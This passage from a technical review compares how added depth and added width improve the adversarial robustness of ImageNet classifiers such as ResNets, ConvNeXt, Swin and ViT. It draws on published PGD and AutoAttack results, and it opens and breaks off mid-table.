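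|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Comprehensive Study*, standard training | Clean images | 75.9% | 77.3% | 78.2% | 2.3 | 9.5% |
| Xie, Tan and colleagues, ReLU | PGD-200, ε = 4 | 33.0% | not given | 39.4% | 6.4 | 9.6% |
| Xie, Tan and colleagues, SiLU | PGD-200, ε = 4 | 42.3% | 45.5% | 46.0% | 3.7 | 6.4% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | PGD-100, ε = 4 | 31.8% | 34.3% | 36.0% | 4.2 | 6.1% |
| *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, baseline | PGD-1000, ε = 16 | 35.8% | 39.1% | 40.4% | 4.6 | 7.1% |
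| *A Comprehensive Study*, adversarial training | AutoAttack, ε = 4 | 34.1% | 42.2% | 46.7% | 12.6 | 19.1% |

Every adversarial series gains more points than standard training does, but only one clearly gains more as a share of the remaining errors. Standard training still benefits a good deal from depth in this range, so the contrast is weaker than it is beyond 152 layers.

The contrast is clearer when standard and adversarially trained networks both classify unperturbed images. Increasing depth from 50 to 152 layers removes 9.5% of the errors after standard training. After adversarial training, it removes 10.7% for Shafahi and colleagues, 12.8% for the ε = 16 baseline, 13.9% for the SiLU networks and 18.6% in *A Comprehensive Study*.

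The 12.6-point gain under AutoAttack matters because Xie and Yuille tested their deep networks only with PGD. Deeper networks lost less accuracy when AutoAttack replaced PGD-100, with drops of 4.6 points for ResNet-50, 4.3 for ResNet-101 and 2.9 for ResNet-152. If added layers merely made gradient attacks less effective, the drops should have grown with depth. With only 1,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but the 12.6-point gain is far larger.

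Part of this gain may come from a recipe that suits large networks better than small ones. Another group's adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 36.9% accuracy in the same AutoAttack test, 2.8 points more than the ResNet-50 in the table. Bai and colleagues found that strong image distortion over-regularized ResNet-50 during adversarial training and made it unstable to train. ResNet-152 may be large enough to benefit from such distortion. That would match Bello and colleagues' finding that deep networks need more regularization to make use of their layers, and it suggests that a better recipe can increase or reduce the gain from depth.

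### Depth and denoising blocks at ε = 16

Denoising blocks can also substitute for considerable extra depth. Xie, Wu and colleagues added four to ResNet-152, which raised its robust accuracy under targeted PGD-10 at ε = 16 from 52.5% to 55.7%. This 3.2-point gain is slightly larger than the 2.8-point gain from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152, which has 17 more ordinary blocks.

Their control adds four ordinary blocks instead, and they show its result only as a curve. At the rate of gain from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152, four more ordinary blocks would add about 0.5 points.

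The denoising blocks depend on a 1×1 convolution and a shortcut as well as averaging. Without the convolution, which follows the average, accuracy under PGD-100 fell from 45.5% to 36.8%. Without the shortcut around the block, the network did not train. Averaging removes useful detail along with the noise, and the convolution and shortcut seem to let the network keep that detail.

They also won a 2018 competition with a wider network, a ResNeXt-101 with a denoising block after every residual block. Its accuracy was 56.0% under PGD-10 and 40.4% under PGD-100, compared with 55.7% and 45.5% for the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks. The training settings differed slightly, so this comparison does not show that width is worse than depth.

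*Robust Principles* (2023) gives a later example of structure mattering more than depth. With a fast form of adversarial training, ResNet-152 was 3.3 to 5.8 points more robust than ResNet-50 in three tests. A redesigned ResNet-50 was more robust than ResNet-152 in all three, with 26 million parameters compared with 60 million.

### Network size before 2019

The belief that robust networks need to be large goes back at least to Kurakin and colleagues' work on Inception v3. They varied the network's width and measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy on adversarial images to accuracy on clean ones. Without adversarial training, this ratio was highest at an intermediate width. With adversarial training, the ratio for one-step attacks rose steadily with width and came close to 1 at double width. Against attacks with several steps, wider networks usually did better, but none had a ratio close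 to 1.

They also tried training on multi-step attacks but gained no robustness, and suggested that this might require much larger models. Later results suggest that the cause was the training method rather than model size. Half of the images in their batches were clean, and their network used ordinary BN. Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152 had no accuracy under PGD-2000 after PGD-5 training with the same combination.

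Shafahi and colleagues trained ResNet-50, which is about the size of Inception v3, on adversarial images from PGD-2. It reached 36.3% accuracy under PGD-100 at ε = 4, slightly more than the 36.0% their ResNet-152 reached with the free method. But the ResNet-152 took less time to train, about 2.4 times as long as a ResNet-50 with the free method, compared with about 3.5 times as long for the ResNet-50 with PGD-2.

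## Depth against width under a fixed number of parameters

Xie and Yuille's deeper networks also had more parameters, so testing the effect of depth alone requires keeping the number of parameters fixed. Doubling the depth then means dividing the width by about 1.4, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. *Step by Step Network* (2025), which is not about adversarial training, argues that with a fixed amount of computation, very deep residual networks can end up too narrow to benefit from their depth.

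Moving blocks between stages (the groups of blocks in a ResNet) avoids some of this narrowing. A block in ResNet-50's last stage has about 4.5 million weights, 64 times as many as one in the first. Removing a few late blocks therefore frees enough parameters for many early ones.

### The width-to-depth ratio

*Robust Principles* searched for the best balance by training randomly generated ImageNet networks with about 26 million parameters, the size of ResNet-50. The networks had three to six stages, with up to 60 blocks and 1,000 channels in each. To keep the search affordable, the team used fast adversarial training, which perturbs each image with a single gradient step. They described each network by one number:

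$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

Here n is the number of stages, Dᵢ the number of blocks in stage i, and Wᵢ the number of channels in its 3×3 convolutions. A low ratio means a deep, narrow network. The sum leaves out the last stage because earlier work found that shrinking that stage improves robustness.

ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its four stages, with widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. Its ratio of width to depth, averaged over the first three stages, is (64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6)/3 = 32. The proposed design has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks, with listed widths of 36, 72, 140 and 270, so its ratio is (36/5 + 72/8 + 140/13)/3, or about 9.

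Clean and robust accuracy both tended to rise as the ratio fell, but training became unstable when the ratio was near zero. The team selected the most accurate tenth of the networks under PGD-10 at each of ε = 2, 4 and 8. The ratios of the three groups overlapped between 7.5 and 13.5.

However, the drop from 32 to 9 exaggerates the change. The new design splits each 3×3 convolution into two groups of channels, and the listed widths appear to include only one group. If they were the full widths, the network would have about 9 million parameters instead of 26 million. Counting all the channels gives a ratio of about 18, outside the recommended range, so the range probably holds only for widths counted per group.

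The ratio also does little to distinguish very deep standard ResNets from one another. It is 14.8 for ResNet-152 and 11.3 for ResNet-200. For ResNet-638 it would be between 9.4 and 9.7, depending on whether the extra blocks are in the second or third stage. Tripling the depth of ResNet-200 hardly changes the ratio because most of the resulting value comes from the first stage, which has only three blocks.

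### Moving blocks out of the last stage

The new layout raised ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 4 from 30.6% to 33.9%, a gain of 3.28 points with about 0.1 million more parameters. Clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The team trained each network three times, and the standard deviation of the robust accuracies was at most 0.15 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

*RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, helps to separate the effect of the number of blocks from that of the widths. It kept ResNet-50's widths and changed only the number of blocks in each stage. Using 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in the four stages raised robust accuracy from 30.4% to 33.3%. Splitting the 3×3 convolutions into two groups and adjusting the widths then added only 0.6 points.

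This change takes the network from 50 to 83 layers. Removing two blocks from the last stage cuts about 8.9 million parameters, and adding 13 blocks to the first three stages adds about 9.1 million. The total number of parameters stays nearly the same, but the new network's 27 blocks need about 1.7 times as much computation as the original 16, so the comparison doesn't hold computation fixed.

It does not isolate depth either, because the last stage shrinks from about 15 million parameters to 6 million. *Robust Principles* cites earlier evidence that a smaller last stage makes a network's output less sensitive to changes in its input. Two of Peng and colleagues' other networks also suggest that the size of the last stage matters. A layout with 1, 1, 15 and 1 blocks has only two more blocks than ResNet-50 but is 1.0 point more robust. Another network kept ResNet-50's depth of 16 blocks but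 had wider early stages and a narrower last stage, and it was 1.6 points more robust.

They tried 36 layouts with ResNet-50's widths, most of them with between 25 and 26 million parameters. Sorting the four-stage layouts by their number of blocks, with ResNet-50 included, shows a clear trend:

| Blocks | Layouts | Mean accuracy, PGD-10, ε = 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 3 | 29.3% | 28.8–29.8% |
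| 14–19 | 12 | 30.8% | 29.1–31.7% |
| 22–34 | 8 | 32.1% | 31.0–33.3% |

The distribution of blocks across stages matters about as much as the total number of blocks. A network with 2, 12, 12 and 1 blocks in its four stages has the same 27 blocks as the best layout and nearly the same number of parameters, but its robust accuracy is 1.9 points lower. Peng and colleagues recommend making each of the first three stages deeper than the one before it and keeping the last stage very short.

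Three-stage networks did about as well as four-stage ones. The best three-stage network had 41 blocks and 33.2% robust accuracy, but three-stage networks need more computation because more of their blocks process large feature maps. No five-stage network exceeded 29.9%, and the only six-stage network had 20.0%. These results are not good evidence against extra stages themselves, because every extra stage was as wide as ResNet-50's last one and used so many parameters that the six-stage network had only one block per stage, or 20 layers in total.

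### Deeper and narrower networks

Peng and colleagues also trained a series of networks in which they increased the depth and reduced every width to keep the total near 25.5 million parameters. This is the closest test of the question that the 638-layer network leaves open. The proportions between the stages stay roughly the same, and the deepest network has 326 layers. The ratios below count channels per group:

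| Blocks | Layers | Ratio | Clean accuracy | PGD-10, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26 | 73.8 | 54.3% | 29.1% |
| 14 | 44 | 32.2 | 57.3% | 31.5% |
| 21 | 65 | 17.2 | 57.1% | 32.3% |
| 27 | 83 | 12.0 | 57.2% | 33.1% |
| 42 | 128 | 6.4 | 57.7% | 33.2% |
| 54 | 164 | 4.4 | 61.4% | 27.2% |
| 108 | 326 | 1.6 | 55.8% | 31.3% |

Increasing depth from 26 to 83 layers without adding parameters gains 4.0 points. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 finding in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* that deep, narrow networks are more robust at equal computation. Going from 83 to 128 layers gains only another 0.1 points.

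The drop at 164 layers looks like catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but not multi-step attacks. The 164-layer network's clean accuracy jumps by 3.6 points, while its accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 8 falls to 5.7%, compared with 14.9% for the 128-layer network. The 326-layer network does not show this pattern but is slightly less robust than the 44-layer network.

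Fast training may be responsible for much of this, since it is fragile even at ordinary depths. When Peng and colleagues changed only the first convolution of ResNet-50, from 7×7 to 5×5, robust accuracy fell to 0.1%. Their networks also trained for only 15 epochs. Short training favored width over depth in Bello and colleagues' experiments, so the 326-layer network may have needed longer training.

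At larger sizes, whether depth or width helped more depended on the starting network. Peng and colleagues enlarged a redesigned 83-layer network from 26 to 46 million parameters in two ways. Adding blocks and widening the network by about 17% gave 42.1% accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 4, while adding only channels gave 41.4%.

They then enlarged the deeper one, which had 113 layers, to 104 million parameters, about the lowest estimate of ResNet-638's size. Widening it gave 43.8%, while networks of the same size with 134 and 164 layers reached 43.1% and 42.9%. These are single runs, but the differences are larger than the usual variation between the group's repeated runs. So at this size, under fast training, going beyond 113 layers was worse than widening.

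Three smaller networks ranked in the same order, with similar gaps between them, when the team replaced fast training with full adversarial training, which uses several attack steps. This result supports using the fast method to compare designs of moderate depth. It gives little support for using it on very deep networks, because none of the three had more than 83 layers.

### Depth and width under full adversarial training

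The results from full training do not hold the number of parameters fixed, but they allow a comparison of what depth and width gain for the parameters they add. WRN-50-2 and WRN-101-2 are versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with twice as many channels in the 3×3 convolutions. The attack is AutoAttack at ε = 4:

| Network | Blocks | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
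| ResNet-50 | 16 | 26 million | 63.9% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 45 million | 67.1% | 39.8% |
| WRN-50-2 | 16 | 69 million | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| WRN-101-2 | 33 | 127 million | 69.3% | 42.0% |
| Redesigned ResNet-50 | 27 | 26 million | 70.2% | 44.1% |
| Redesigned ResNet-101 | 37 | 46 million | 71.9% | 46.3% |
| Redesigned WRN-101-2 | 37 | 104 million | 73.4% | 48.9% |

Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 adds about 19 million parameters and gains 4.8 points, while doubling the width of ResNet-101 adds about 82 million and gains only 2.2 points. This comparison favors depth partly because the widening starts from a stronger network, which may be harder to improve. But widening ResNet-50 directly adds 43 million parameters and gains 3.2 points, which is still a smaller gain than from adding depth.

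ResNet-101 is 1.6 points more robust than WRN-50-2 under AutoAttack and 1.9 points more robust under PGD-100, with 24 million fewer parameters, although WRN-50-2 is more accurate on clean images. The AutoAttack scores come from 5,000 validation images and each have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the lead under AutoAttack alone would be weak evidence. The deeper network is also more robust with fast training. In *Robust Principles*, ResNet-152 reaches 35.9% accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 4, compared with 34.1% for WRN-50-2, which has 9 million more parameters.

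The redesigned ResNet-101 gains only 2.1 points over the redesigned ResNet-50 for about 20 million more parameters, but it has only 37% more blocks, whereas the original ResNet-101 has about twice as many blocks as the original ResNet-50. Per doubling of blocks, the gain is between 4.6 and 4.7 points for both pairs, so the smaller gain does not necessarily mean that depth has become less useful. However, the redesigned ResNet-101 is also 17% wider, which accounts for some of its gain.

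Depth has a smaller advantage over width in the redesigned family than in the standard ResNets. In the standard ResNets, going from 50 to 101 layers gains about 6 points per doubling of parameters, while widening ResNet-101 gains 1.5. In the redesigned family, the step that mostly adds depth gains 2.6 points per doubling, and the step that only adds width gains 2.3. Depth may look so good in standard ResNets partly because ResNet-50 has too few early blocks for its size.

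The redesigned ResNet-50 is also more robust than WRN-101-2, with about a fifth of the parameters. Its new layout accounts for only 3.3 of the 9.1 points that the whole redesign gained under PGD-10 at ε = 4 with fast training. SiLU added 3.2 points. Squeeze-and-excitation modules, which rescale the channels in each block, added 1.5, and gentler downsampling with more channels at the start of the network added 1.0.

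### Very deep networks at a matched size

Nobody seems to have trained networks with several hundred layers at a matched number of parameters using a full multi-step attack. Recent ImageNet studies don't establish how depth compares with width under these conditions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average across 36 vision models. That study used attacks that don't need access to the network and did not separate depth from width. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares an adversarially trained ResNet-101 with newer architectures, but the newer ones were trained for longer, with a different optimizer and stronger image distortion.

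The amount of computation required is one likely reason for the gap. *Generalist++* (2025), which proposes a new form of adversarial training, notes that computation still limits its use on large datasets, and its own ImageNet tests cover only ResNet-50 and WRN-50-2. *NERO-Net* (2026) criticizes this research for studying only adversarially trained networks, mostly ResNets, which makes it hard to tell how much robustness comes from the architecture itself.

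The missing experiment could use ResNet-638 with every width halved. This would reduce its parameters and computation to about a quarter, so it would need roughly as much computation as ResNet-152 and have no more parameters. If narrow layers used the GPUs as efficiently as wide ones, one adversarial training run would take about 7,000 GPU-hours instead of 24,000 to 28,000. With Xie and Yuille's recipe, the baseline would be ResNet-152's 42.2% accuracy under PGD-2000 at ε = 16.

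## Depth in adversarially trained ConvNeXt and transformer models

ConvNeXt and vision transformers have largely replaced plain ResNets in work on ImageNet. Both come in standard sizes, and many steps from one size to the next change only the number of blocks or only the number of channels. Comparing robustness across these steps can therefore separate the effect of depth from that of width, as long as the networks share a training recipe.

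### The sizes of ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt as a modernized ResNet. Each block has a 7×7 convolution that filters every channel separately, then a 1×1 convolution that increases the number of channels fourfold and another that reduces it again. The vision transformers (ViTs) discussed here divide images into patches of 16×16 pixels, and each block uses self-attention to exchange information between all patches. The Swin transformer limits attention to small windows and, like a ResNet, has four stages, each with more channels than the last.

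| Network | Blocks per stage | Channels per stage | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 3, 3, 9, 3 | 96, 192, 384, 768 | 28.6 million |
| ConvNeXt-S | 3, 3, 27, 3 | 96, 192, 384, 768 | 50.1 million |
| ConvNeXt-B | 3, 3, 27, 3 | 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 88.6 million |
| ConvNeXt-L | 3, 3, 27, 3 | 192, 384, 768, 1,536 | 197.8 million |
| Swin-S | 2, 2, 18, 2 | 96, 192, 384, 768 | 50 million |
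| Swin-B | 2, 2, 18, 2 | 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 87.8 million |
| Swin-L | 2, 2, 18, 2 | 192, 384, 768, 1,536 | 196.5 million |
| ViT-S | 12 | 384 | 22.1 million |
| ViT-M | 12 | 512 | 38.8 million |
| ViT-B | 12 | 768 | 86.6 million |

In the two studies that supply most of the results below, only the step from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-S adds depth alone. It doubles the number of blocks, from 18 to 36, and leaves every width unchanged. With three layers per block, plus the stem (the input layer), three downsampling layers and the classifier, the network grows from 59 layers to 113. All the other steps in the table add width at constant depth. Going from Swin-T to Swin-S would also add only depth (12 blocks), but neither study trained Swin-T adversarially.

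ConvNeXt and transformer models use layer normalization and the smooth activation GELU, so their results can show whether depth helps when batch normalization and ReLU don't complicate the comparison.

### Adding blocks compared with adding channels

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained ConvNeXts and ViTs at ε = 4, using two steps of AutoAttack's version of PGD. They started from the weights of normally trained networks and heavily distorted the images. The results below are for models trained adversarially for 50 epochs and tested with AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* covers larger versions, most of them trained for 300 epochs and all tested with AutoAttack on 1,000 images.

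| Experiment | Step | Change | Parameters added | Robust gain, ε = 4 (points) | Gain per 10 million parameters | Standard-training gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T to S | twice the blocks | 21.5 million | 5.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-S to B | a third wider | 38.5 million | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-S to M | a third wider | 16.8 million | 8.0 | 4.8 | not given |
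| Singh and colleagues | ViT-M to B | half as wide again | 47.7 million | 2.8 | 0.6 | not given |
| *A Comprehensive Study* | ConvNeXt-S to B | a third wider | 38.5 million | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *A Comprehensive Study* | ConvNeXt-B to L | half as wide again | 109 million | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *A Comprehensive Study* | Swin-S to B | a third wider | 38 million | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| *A Comprehensive Study* | Swin-B to L | half as wide again | 109 million | 5.0 | 0.5 | not given |
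| *A Comprehensive Study* | ViT-S to B | twice as wide | 64.5 million | 6.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The standard-training gain from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-S is based on the original ConvNeXt results of 82.1% and 83.1%. The other standard-training gains are from *A Comprehensive Study*.

Doubling the number of blocks in ConvNeXt raises robust accuracy from 46.5% to 52.3%, somewhat more than the gain of 4.6 to 4.7 points per doubling in Peng and colleagues' fully trained ResNets. The doubling removes 10.9% of the robust errors, compared with 5.6% of the errors in standard training. Depth therefore still improves adversarial training more than standard training, both in percentage points and in the share of errors removed, and this effect does not require ReLU or batch normalization.

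Singh and colleagues also left out stochastic depth, which the standard ConvNeXt recipe uses to limit overfitting, but the deeper network still gained a lot. This is consistent with adversarial perturbations themselves limiting overfitting, although the starting weights came from standard training that may have used stochastic depth.

Adding blocks to ConvNeXt-T gains five times as much per parameter as widening ConvNeXt-S. This doesn't show that depth is generally better than width, because widening ViT-S gains even more per parameter. In both families, the step up from the smallest network gains the most, whether it adds depth or width.

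The two families' gains are more similar when both have the same kind of stem. ConvNeXt and ViT normally start with a layer that cuts the image into separate patches. Singh and colleagues replaced this layer with a convolutional stem, a few small convolutions with overlapping inputs. With this stem, going from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-S adds only depth and gains 4.9 points, while going from ViT-S to ViT-M adds only width and gains 4.8. Both gains are about 6.0 points per doubling of parameters. The next step, to the B size, adds only width in both families and gains 2.4 points per doubling in ConvNeXt and 3.3 in ViT.

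The training recipe also varies slightly across these steps. Singh and colleagues report batch sizes of 1,392 for their small models, 1,024 for the medium ones and 756 or 864 for the large ones. They chose the final weights by accuracy under a one-step attack for small models and a ten-step attack for larger ones. The starting weights of the three ViTs also came from different standard recipes. These differences alone are unlikely to explain a 5.8-point gain, but they could account for a good part of the 2-point gains.

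The conclusion of *A Comprehensive Study* suggests that its large models started from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a dataset of about 14 million images. This probably matters little, because such weights changed Swin-B's robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. A bigger problem is that the test set has only 1,000 images, so the gains from ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-B and from Swin-S to Swin-B are too small to mean much individually, although Singh and colleagues' larger test gives a similar result for ConvNeXt.

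ConvNeXt-S also has a smaller share of its parameters in the last stage than ConvNeXt-T. That stage has about 14 million parameters in both networks, which is half of the total in ConvNeXt-T and less than a third in ConvNeXt-S. Since ResNets with a smaller last stage are more robust, the placement of the 18 extra blocks may matter as well as their number. The width-to-depth ratio recommended for ResNets does not help here, because for ConvNeXt-S it is about 37 when counting all channels and below 1 when counting channels per group.

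Training a ConvNeXt with the 18 blocks of ConvNeXt-T and the widths of ConvNeXt-B would largely show how much depth itself matters. This network would have about 50.3 million parameters, almost exactly as many as ConvNeXt-S. If it reached 52.3%, depth would have no particular advantage at this size, but if it stayed near 48%, most of the 5.8 points would come from depth. The comparison should be feasible, since all of Singh and colleagues' experiments together took about 20,000 GPU-hours on A100s, less than the estimate for adversarially training ResNet-638 once on older GPUs.

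### Training length

Larger networks often learn faster, so short training can exaggerate the benefit of size. This seems to have happened with the ViTs. With convolutional stems, ViT-B was 8.6 points more robust than ViT-S after 50 epochs. The gap narrowed to 6.6 points after 250 epochs for ViT-B and 300 for ViT-S.

Longer training narrowed the gap between ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-B only slightly, from 6.9 to 6.7 points. Singh and colleagues did not train ConvNeXt-S for longer, so it is unclear how much of the 6.7 points comes from depth and how much from width. But the small change makes it less likely that the gain from depth is an artifact of short training.

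For ConvNeXt-T, adding depth is also a better use of computation than training for more epochs. Increasing training from 50 to 300 epochs took six times as much computation and raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points, while doubling the number of blocks took about twice as much computation and raised it by 5.8 points. Longer training helped ViT-S more, raising its robust accuracy by 4.8 points.

### Architecture and training recipe

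*A Comprehensive Study* concludes that larger models are more robust. This conclusion is about size in general, because its ResNets grow by depth while its ConvNeXts, Swins and ViTs grow by width. The ResNets gained 12.6 points between 50 and 152 layers. The study's closest comparison of depth with width is between ResNet-101 and WRN-50-2, a widened ResNet-50. WRN-50-2 reached 39.3%, 2.9 points less than ResNet-101, which agrees with the other comparisons of these two networks.

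Its other main conclusion is that modern design matters most, in particular splitting the image into patches and using larger kernels and fewer activation and normalization layers. ConvNeXt-S, with 50 million parameters, reached 54.3%, 7.6 points more than ResNet-152 with 60 million. The newer networks clearly outperformed ordinary ResNets, but they also trained for 300 epochs instead of 95 and used a different optimizer.

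Singh and colleagues' results suggest that the training recipe explains much of the difference. They trained ConvNeXt-T with a basic recipe first and then improved it:

| Training of ConvNeXt-T | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, random cropping only | 64.0% | 37.1% |
| Start from standard-training weights | 69.4% | 41.6% |
| Add heavy image distortion | 71.0% | 46.5% |
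| Train for 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.4% | 48.6% |

With the basic recipe, ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy is only 1.6 points higher than the 35.5% of Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU. The better recipe adds another 11.5 points, about twice the gain from doubling the depth. Modern design may still matter by letting the better recipe work, since heavy distortion made ResNet-50 unstable to train. But heavy distortion could disrupt ConvNeXt too, and its training failed when Singh and colleagues started from random weights.

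They also found that replacing the patch layer with a convolutional stem raised ViT-S from 39.2% to 44.0% and ConvNeXt-T from 46.5% to 47.5%. Cutting the image into patches, one of the modern features listed, therefore seems to reduce robustness, if anything. The other features may help, but neither study tested them one at a time in adversarial training.

Results from other groups show that the training recipe matters a lot even when the architecture is fixed. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested publicly available networks with AutoAttack at ε = 4, using the same 1,000 images as *A Comprehensive Study*. Three Swin-B networks, each trained by a different group, scored 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7%. This 18.9-point spread is larger than any gain from depth in the experiments above, so comparing a deep network from one group with a shallow one from another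 is almost useless for measuring the effect of depth.

### Results at larger ε

Most of these networks were trained at ε = 4, but which of two networks is more robust can depend on the ε of the attack. *A Comprehensive Study* compared its ResNet-152 with the ResNet-152 with denoising blocks that Xie, Wu and colleagues had trained at ε = 16. (The study's main text also gives 16, but its appendix gives 8.) Under AutoAttack at ε = 4, the plain network had 46.7% accuracy and the denoising network 41.0%. The denoising network was more robust at ε = 8, but this came with lower accuracy on clean and slightly perturbed images.

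The comparison also includes a rare AutoAttack result for a network trained with the code that Xie and Yuille used. At ε = 4, its accuracy fell from 48.8% under PGD-100 to 41.0% under AutoAttack, a drop of 7.8 points, while the plain ResNet-152 lost only 2.9 points. Xie and Yuille's PGD scores may therefore be too high by more than a couple of points, though the error could be similar at every depth.

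Size still helps somewhat beyond ε = 4. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-B networks with convolutional stems for another 25 epochs at ε = 8, after which they reached 29.6% and 33.2% under AutoAttack at ε = 8. The larger network led by 3.6 points, compared with 4 to 5 points at ε = 4 before the extra training. ConvNeXt-B is both deeper and wider than ConvNeXt-T, so this comparison does not isolate depth. Neither study trained the newer architectures at Xie and Yuille's ε = 16.

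### Corruptions and attacks unlike those in training

Larger networks also do better on ImageNet-C, a set of validation images with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. This is a different measurement from robust accuracy, because nobody chooses the corruption to fool a particular network. *A Comprehensive Study* scores it as 100 minus the average error relative to AlexNet, an early convolutional network, so higher is better:

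| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 29.6 | 20.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 30.7 | 24.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.5 | 36.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 53.2 | 38.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 55.4 | 40.7 |

Tripling the depth of ResNet-50 gains 7.4 points with standard training and 9.1 with adversarial training, so the large gap in favor of adversarial training mostly disappears. Adversarial training also lowers the score of every network in the table. A network can therefore gain from depth on corrupted images without becoming harder to attack. The same caution applies to Zimmerli and colleagues' finding that larger models resist attacks made without access to the network.

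Singh and colleagues also tested an ℓ2 attack, which the networks had not been trained against. The attack has full access to the network but limits the total length of the perturbation (the square root of its summed squares) instead of the change to each pixel value. Doubling ConvNeXt-T's blocks from 18 to 36 raised accuracy under this attack from 38.1% to 43.8%. Keeping the 18 blocks but replacing the patch layer at the start of the network with two small convolutions raised accuracy more, to 47.8%, with only 0.1% more parameters.

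### The strongest robust ImageNet networks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The comparison in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* includes most of the highest-ranked ImageNet networks from February 2025. These are some of the strongest, along with Peng and colleagues' largest redesigned ResNet and a ViT-B:

| Network | Blocks | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 4 |
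|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, *A Comprehensive Study* | 24 | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| Swin-L, trained with a method called MIMIR | 24 | 196.8 million | 79.0% | 61.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 36 | 198.1 million | 78.1% | 60.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, *A Comprehensive Study* | 36 | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 36 | 88.8 million | 77.1% | 58.5% |
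| ViT-B with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 12 | 87.1 million | 76.8% | 56.0% |
| Redesigned ResNet, Peng and colleagues | 37 | 104.1 million | 74.6% | 49.6% |

The comparison leaves out three entries built on ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, and later entries may have changed the ranking. But none of these networks has close to the 212 blocks in ResNet-638. The top four have nearly 200 million parameters because they are wide, and they are as deep as the S versions. ViT-B has only 12 blocks and is 6.4 points more robust than the redesigned ResNet with 37 blocks, although transformer and ResNet blocks perform different computations.

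High robustness evidently does not require hundreds of layers, but these networks might still improve with more. When Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXts with convolutional stems were all trained for 50 epochs, the added depth from size T to S gained more than twice as much as the added width from S to B. The leaderboard shows a larger gain from S to B, with scores of 50.1%, 53.6% and 58.5% for T, S and B. It is a poor guide to the effect of depth, however, because its T and B versions appear to be the ones trained for 300 and 250 epochs, while the S version had only 50.

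The largest published experiment has the same difficulty on a much bigger scale. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained transformers on web-scale data. To reduce the compute needed, they did most of the training with weak attacks on reduced inputs, then trained briefly with stronger attacks on full-size images. Their ViT-g, trained on a dataset of about a billion images, beat the previous AutoAttack record at ε = 4 by 11.4 points.

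ViT-g has about a billion parameters, with 40 blocks and 1,408 channels, compared with 12 blocks and 768 channels in ViT-B. It was also trained on more data. The extra data may be especially important when the network trains on it adversarially. Singh and colleagues used ImageNet-21K only for standard pretraining before adversarial training, and this changed robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Isolating the effect of depth at the scale of ViT-g would require training a 12-block transformer with the same number of parameters on the same data. That transformer would have about 2,600 channels.

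## What the results say about the function a robust network must learn

Xie and Yuille argue that depth helps because adversarial images have a more complex distribution than clean images, and ResNet-152 is too small to fit it. They infer this underfitting indirectly, from the failure of mixed training and the higher robust accuracy of deeper networks.

PGD computes its perturbations against the current network, so ResNet-638 and ResNet-152 train on different distributions of adversarial images. But both networks have to approximate the same function, one that gives the correct label everywhere in the box around each image.

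Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, write down such a function for two classes of images, A and B:

$$f(x) = \frac{d(x,B)-d(x,A)}{d(x,A)+d(x,B)}$$

Here d(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest image in A. The function is positive when x is closer to A and negative when it is closer to B. If every image in A is at least 2r away from every image in B, no perturbation smaller than r can change the sign. The function is also smooth, with a slope of at most 1/r.

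A robust classifier therefore exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that the classes in real datasets are, and concluded that the problem lay in the training algorithms rather than the task. Li and colleagues object that a network may need an enormous number of parameters to approximate f, even though f is smooth.

### Four explanations

A network could fall short of the robust function for at least four reasons, which predict different things about training loss and depth:

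| Explanation | Training loss | Effect of added depth |
|---|---|---|
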